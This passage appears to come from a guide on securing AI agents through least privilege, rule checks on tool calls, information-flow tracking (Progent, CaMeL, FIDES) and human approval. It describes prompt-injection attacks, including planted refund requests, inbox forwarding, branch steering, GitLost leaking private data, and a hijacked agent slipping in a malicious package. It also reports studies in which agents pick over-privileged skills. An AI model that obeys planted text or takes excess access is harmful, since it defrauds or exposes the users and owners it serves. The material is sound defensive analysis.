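Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses. All 119 servers they tested that did use OAuth had at least one flaw. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found even less use of OAuth, which was missing from 380 of the 414 servers audited. The two studies selected their servers differently, so the gap doesn't show a trend.

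Missing authentication and excess permission are separate but related problems, because a server that doesn't identify its callers can't give the triage agent less access than the developer.

Other studies measure whether agents choose more power than they need when no attacker is involved. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a choice of skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Several skills could complete each request, but some had broader privileges than others. The models failed to choose an acceptably narrow skill in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, mostly because they chose one that was too powerful. The researchers didn't tell the models to prefer the least privileged option or show them the privilege ratings, so the test measured how they choose by default.

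*OverAct* (2026) found that agents accessed more information than a request required, and did so much more often when requests were vaguer. *SkillScope* (2026) tested published skills with 16,743 user tasks, of which 7,033 (42%) triggered actions the task didn't need. Narrower credentials would limit this overreach by agents as well as what an attacker could make them do.

Models do better when they choose permissions from a list. In Xu's test, six leading models chose among sets of permissions that were each sufficient for the task, and 99.0% of their 1,708 choices could not be narrowed without losing something the task needed. A developer could therefore ask a model to draft the permissions for a task before it reads any outside text. Someone would still need to check the draft, because in 22.1% of choices another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

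People also grant more permissions than programs need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the paper's tool identified only 1,896 as necessary. Wildcards, which grant many permissions at once, greatly increased the excess. These applications run fixed code, so their developers could have worked out most of the necessary permissions in advance.

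*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies excess authority as a factor in at least six of the eleven real attacks on agents it examines. It also finds uncontrolled flows of information in all eleven, so least privilege would not have been a complete defence.

### Why the excess is hard to remove

The triage agent does the same job every day, so the shop can list its permissions once. A more open-ended task can change partway through. For example, an agent diagnosing the failing checkout may find that it also needs a library's source code.

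Services also group permissions in ways that don't match tasks. Xu gives the example of an agent that only needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes would work:

| Scope | API methods it allows | Services it covers | Can it change data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

One scope is read-only and the other covers fewer services, so neither is smaller in every respect. An owner worried about sabotage would choose the read-only scope, while one worried about data theft might prefer the scope that covers fewer services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks that Xu built from Microsoft's published permission tables had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of similar tasks on Google's services. Xu did not observe agents at work, so real agents may encounter the problem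 more or less often.

A vendor's risk rating may not be enough to choose between permissions. Two Microsoft permissions can both list and create OAuth grants, and Microsoft gives both its highest risk rating, even though one covers 355 API endpoints and the other covers 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

Dividing scopes more finely would help only up to a point. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope authorises a kind of operation, whereas a user's request implies a particular operation on particular things. Similarly, the refund permission on a Stripe key covers refunds in general, not just the one a user asked for.

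Each denied access request interrupts the work. Frequent requests also lead to careless approvals, which NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone keeps sending login requests until the victim approves one. A developer can avoid many interruptions by granting broad permissions at the start, but any injection during the session can then exploit them.

For open-ended work, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent read anything in one project that holds no secrets, but require approval for changes that are hard to undo. The triage agent should rarely need anything outside its list, so if it requests access to the code, the developer should check which issue it just read.

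## Checking each action outside the model

A customer-service agent has to be able to issue refunds, so narrowing its credentials can't stop it from refunding the wrong person. But the shop can use ordinary software to check each tool call against its order records before the call runs, and planted text can't change the rules that software applies.

The check works only if the agent cannot bypass it, a requirement that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls complete mediation. A credential broker can meet this requirement by holding the only refund key and running the check before adding the key to a request.

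### A rule for refunds

Suppose the small shop's agent asks to refund an amount *a* on an order to a recipient *r*. The checking software looks up the order in the payment records and finds the original charge *C* and the original payer *p*. It also keeps a total *D* of the day's refunds so far, and the shop has set a daily limit *L*. The software allows the refund only if all three conditions hold:

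a ≤ C

r = p

D + a ≤ L

A customer paid $48 for an order. The shop has refunded $130 today, and its daily limit is $200. The rule would give these results:

| Requested refund | Result |
|---|---|
| $500 to the customer's card | Blocked, because it exceeds the charge |
| $48 to another person's account | Blocked, because that person did not pay for the order |
| $48 to the customer's card, for goods the customer has kept | Allowed |
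| $1 to the customer's card, requested in a comment on a bug report | Allowed |

The rule misses a dishonest customer who plants a message saying the parcel never arrived. The amount and recipient match the order, and the new daily total is only $178. If the same customer tried this on another $48 order that day, the total would reach $226 and the software would block the refund. The limit caps the shop's loss but does not detect the fraud. To detect it, the shop could also require a delivery record showing a return or a lost parcel, but then a person would have to handle goodwill refunds.

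The software must take the charge and the payer from the payment records, never from the customer's message or the agent's account of the order. It should subtract earlier refunds from the charge, or the agent could refund the same $48 twice. It also has to check and update the daily total in a single step, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both pass. An attacker could use up the daily limit to delay other customers' refunds, so the shop might send requests above the limit to a person instead of rejecting them.

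### Writing rules for each task

The shop can write its refund rule by hand because refunds always work the same way. An agent with more varied work needs different rules for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts the rules and ordinary code enforces them.

A Progent policy allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent applies the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the task.

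The model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before it reads any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then compares the set of calls allowed by the old policy, A(P), with the set allowed by the new one, A(P′). If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing extra and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. Suppose a planted email tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Even if the model obeys and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver finds that the new policy allows calls the old one didn't, so the change needs approval.

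Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks involve banking, Slack, travel and office work. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the permitted calls before the agent had read anything an attacker could write.

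The researchers left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, such as the refund to the dishonest customer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when they write such policies by hand.

Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, so a developer would have to keep the running total elsewhere to enforce the shop's daily limit. Users can add Progent to a finished agent by sending its traffic through a proxy, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, which in coding agents often include the shell. To check those tools, someone has to build Progent into the agent itself.

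### Tracking where a value came from

The refund rule could compare the recipient with a payment record, but many actions have no such record. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data with its origin and uses the label to restrict where the data can go.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines such labels with a strict division of work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model plans the task, and a quarantined model turns outside text into limited, structured values, such as a client's name. The quarantined model can't call tools. The privileged model writes its plan as a program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks the data each value depends on. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL can then refuse to pass an untrusted value to a sensitive tool.

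Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduce, keeps the usual agent loop but hides untrusted data from the model that plans the work. Suppose the shop's developer asks a FIDES agent to handle a refund request in a public issue, and a stranger has written their own account number there:

1. The developer's request enters the conversation with the label "trusted".
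2. The agent fetches the issue. FIDES labels its text "untrusted", stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to find the account to refund. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted because it came from the issue.
4. The planning model requests a refund with that variable as the recipient. FIDES fills in the account number and keeps its label.
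5. The policy requires a trusted recipient, so FIDES blocks the call.

FIDES would block any account number taken from the issue, even a genuine customer's, without having to check whether it looks suspicious. The agent can instead get the recipient from the payment records, if the shop has labelled them as trusted. The policy can be looser for other arguments. For example, it could allow untrusted text in a reply to the customer, as long as the recipient is trusted.

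Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each piece of data. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES can then stop the agent from posting that summary where Ana or Carl would see it.

### What tracking costs

With GPT-4o and no checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks on AgentDojo. No injection succeeded once Costa and colleagues turned on the policy checks, with or without FIDES's hidden variables. The variables help the agent finish more of its work under those checks. This table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

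| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. An owner who has no checks yet would care more about the total drop in task completion, from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES (a simple average of the four settings).

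A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with the hidden variables. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But FIDES blocks some tasks by design. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. A coding agent that follows a stranger's README to set up a project has the same problem.

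The perfect security result also depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would appear. An owner has to label fields without that knowledge and may overlook a filename or an error message.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes CaMeL's AgentDojo results as strong too. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL completes fewer tasks and requires developers to change the agent's internal design. Both systems also need extra model calls, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that such methods add enough delay to limit their use where speed matters.

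### Choosing between permitted actions

Untrusted text can influence an action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose the plan is to give a refund if someone writes in an issue that the goods arrived broken, and otherwise to send a polite reply. The order number, amount and recipient come from trusted records, but a stranger can still trigger the refund by writing that the goods were broken.

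*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and acknowledges that its extension of CaMeL to several agents permits it. CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to track this influence, so a value that depends on an untrusted condition stays labelled as trusted.

FIDES allows a similar, deliberate exception. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text affect an important action, because one bit can't carry a set of instructions. This is reasonable for checking whether an email contains a meeting request, but risky for refunds, where an attacker needs only a false "yes". Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their AgentDojo tests.

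### Versions for coding agents

None of AgentDojo's four settings involves writing code. *Twin Agent* (2026) applies privilege separation to fixing bugs in real repositories, using two agents. The Safe Agent can run shell commands, while the other can only propose commands, which are never run. The paper's test, SWE-bench-injected, adds malicious instructions, such as to write or delete a file, to GitHub issue descriptions.

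This is closer to a developer's work than booking a hotel is, but both agents can read the output of the commands that do run. The attacks are in the issue descriptions, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the Safe Agent opened a poisoned README or instruction file.

*ROPE* (2026) lets the agent choose its sequence of tool calls, which suits work that changes partway through. Before the agent starts, a model that reads only trusted input specifies where each sensitive argument may come from, such as the user's request. Ordinary code then checks the origin of those arguments before the agent can change anything. Read-only calls always pass, so any tool that can send data out must be listed as state-changing, even if it appears only to read, like the ping command that once leaked secrets from Claude Code.

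### Separating reading from acting

A developer can avoid much of this tracking by designing the agent so that text from strangers never reaches the part that acts. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to do this. In all of them, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects. CaMeL is an example of their "code-then-execute" pattern, and some of the others are much simpler:

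- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A support agent might send a link to the customer's last order or open the password page.
- **Plan-then-execute:** The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, a planted calendar entry can alter the text of the email but can't add a second email.
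- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can get itself misclassified but can't affect how the agent treats the others.

These designs suit narrow jobs. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a general coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent that writes the program sees only that description, so it loses the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on, which is a serious drawback for most projects.

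An owner can use Meta's Rule of Two to decide when a job needs such a separation. The refund agent reads strangers' messages, has access to a payment account and can move money, so it has all three of the rule's properties, and Meta would not let it work unsupervised in a single session. For an internal coding agent that changes production systems, Meta suggests filtering out data from untrusted authors instead. Meta also allows an agent's access to change during a session. For example, an agent could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

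### Proposed outputs on GitHub

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, an agent proposes changes, and separate jobs apply them only after the agent has finished. GitHub says this prevents even a fully compromised agent from modifying the repository directly.

The maintainer chooses which kinds of output the agent may propose. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists default limits for each run, such as one new issue, one comment and three added labels. By default, the agent can comment only on the issue or pull request that started the workflow. These limits would prevent a hijacked agent from flooding a project with comments or changing hundreds of old issues.

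The agent can still remove any label if a maintainer allows label removal without listing which labels. Maintainers can also enable outputs that start another workflow or a new Copilot session. A stranger's text can then influence a second job, which may have more permissions than the first.

Even with separation, a permitted output can contain unsafe content. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports on GitLost, an attack in which instructions in a public issue led an agent in Agentic Workflows to reveal private data in a public comment. Limiting the number of comments doesn't help if one comment contains the secret, so the agent's token still has to exclude private repositories.

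GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* recommends an additional filter that keeps untrusted content away from agents that change code. A simpler agent reads everything that strangers submit and can only add labels and comments. Its decisions affect what the other agents work on, so a maintainer should look at a stranger's issue before passing it to them.

### Asking a person

Coding agents usually ask for approval before they run terminal commands, open files outside the project or delete anything, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. A person can notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a refund for a parcel the customer praised the day before. But too many requests lead to careless approvals, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail.

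It helps to ask for approval less often. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and code handled the rest. The tests didn't measure how carefully real users would read those requests. The shop could set its refund rule to approve small refunds automatically and require the developer's approval only for larger or unusual ones.

The person also has to see the exact action. European payment law has required this for many online payments since 2019. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

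The same principle works for an agent's tool calls. The harness, not the model, should build the approval screen from the tool call. For a refund, it can show the order, amount and recipient, along with the original charge and the message that prompted the request. The approval should cover only that call with those arguments, and expire after use. If the agent changes $5 to $50 after the developer clicks "approve", the harness has to ask again.

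A payment can be unjustified even when the amount and payee match. The developer could still approve the dishonest customer's refund after reading a convincing story about a lost parcel, so the screen should show the delivery record too.

Commands are harder to approve than payments. Someone can check an amount and a payee in seconds, but can tell little from a request to run a project's tests about what the test files will do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that adds a malicious package to a program's code and waits for the developer to install it when the program fails to run, because installing the package itself might require approval. The developer has to catch this when reading the code change.

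### Comparing the checks

The methods require different kinds of preparation, which often determines whether an owner can use them:

| Method | What it can stop | Main cost | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | Forbidden tools, amounts and recipients | Blocks legitimate exceptions | Permitted calls and conditions on their arguments |
| Tracking origins | Untrusted values in sensitive arguments, and leaks of private data | Fewer completed tasks and extra model calls | Labels for data and a policy for each sensitive tool |
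| Separating reading from acting | Direct changes by an agent that has read planted text | Less flexibility, and sometimes less information for the agent | Which part may read what, and which outputs may pass between them |
| Human approval | Unusual actions that a person recognises as wrong | Time and attention | Which actions need approval and what the screen must show |

For refunds, the shop should start with the rule on tool calls, because the payment records already contain most of the data the rule needs. The shop can also require human approval for refunds without a delivery record. Tracking where data came from becomes more useful if the agent also sends messages or handles private data, because a simple list of permitted values isn't enough for those tasks.

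For a coding agent, the easiest first step is usually to separate the job that proposes a change from the job that merges it. The agent can keep its tools and still read the documentation, and the project loses only automatic merging. Checks on tool names, labels and outputs won't find a backdoor in the proposed code, so the project still needs code review, which an attacker may also try to manipulate.
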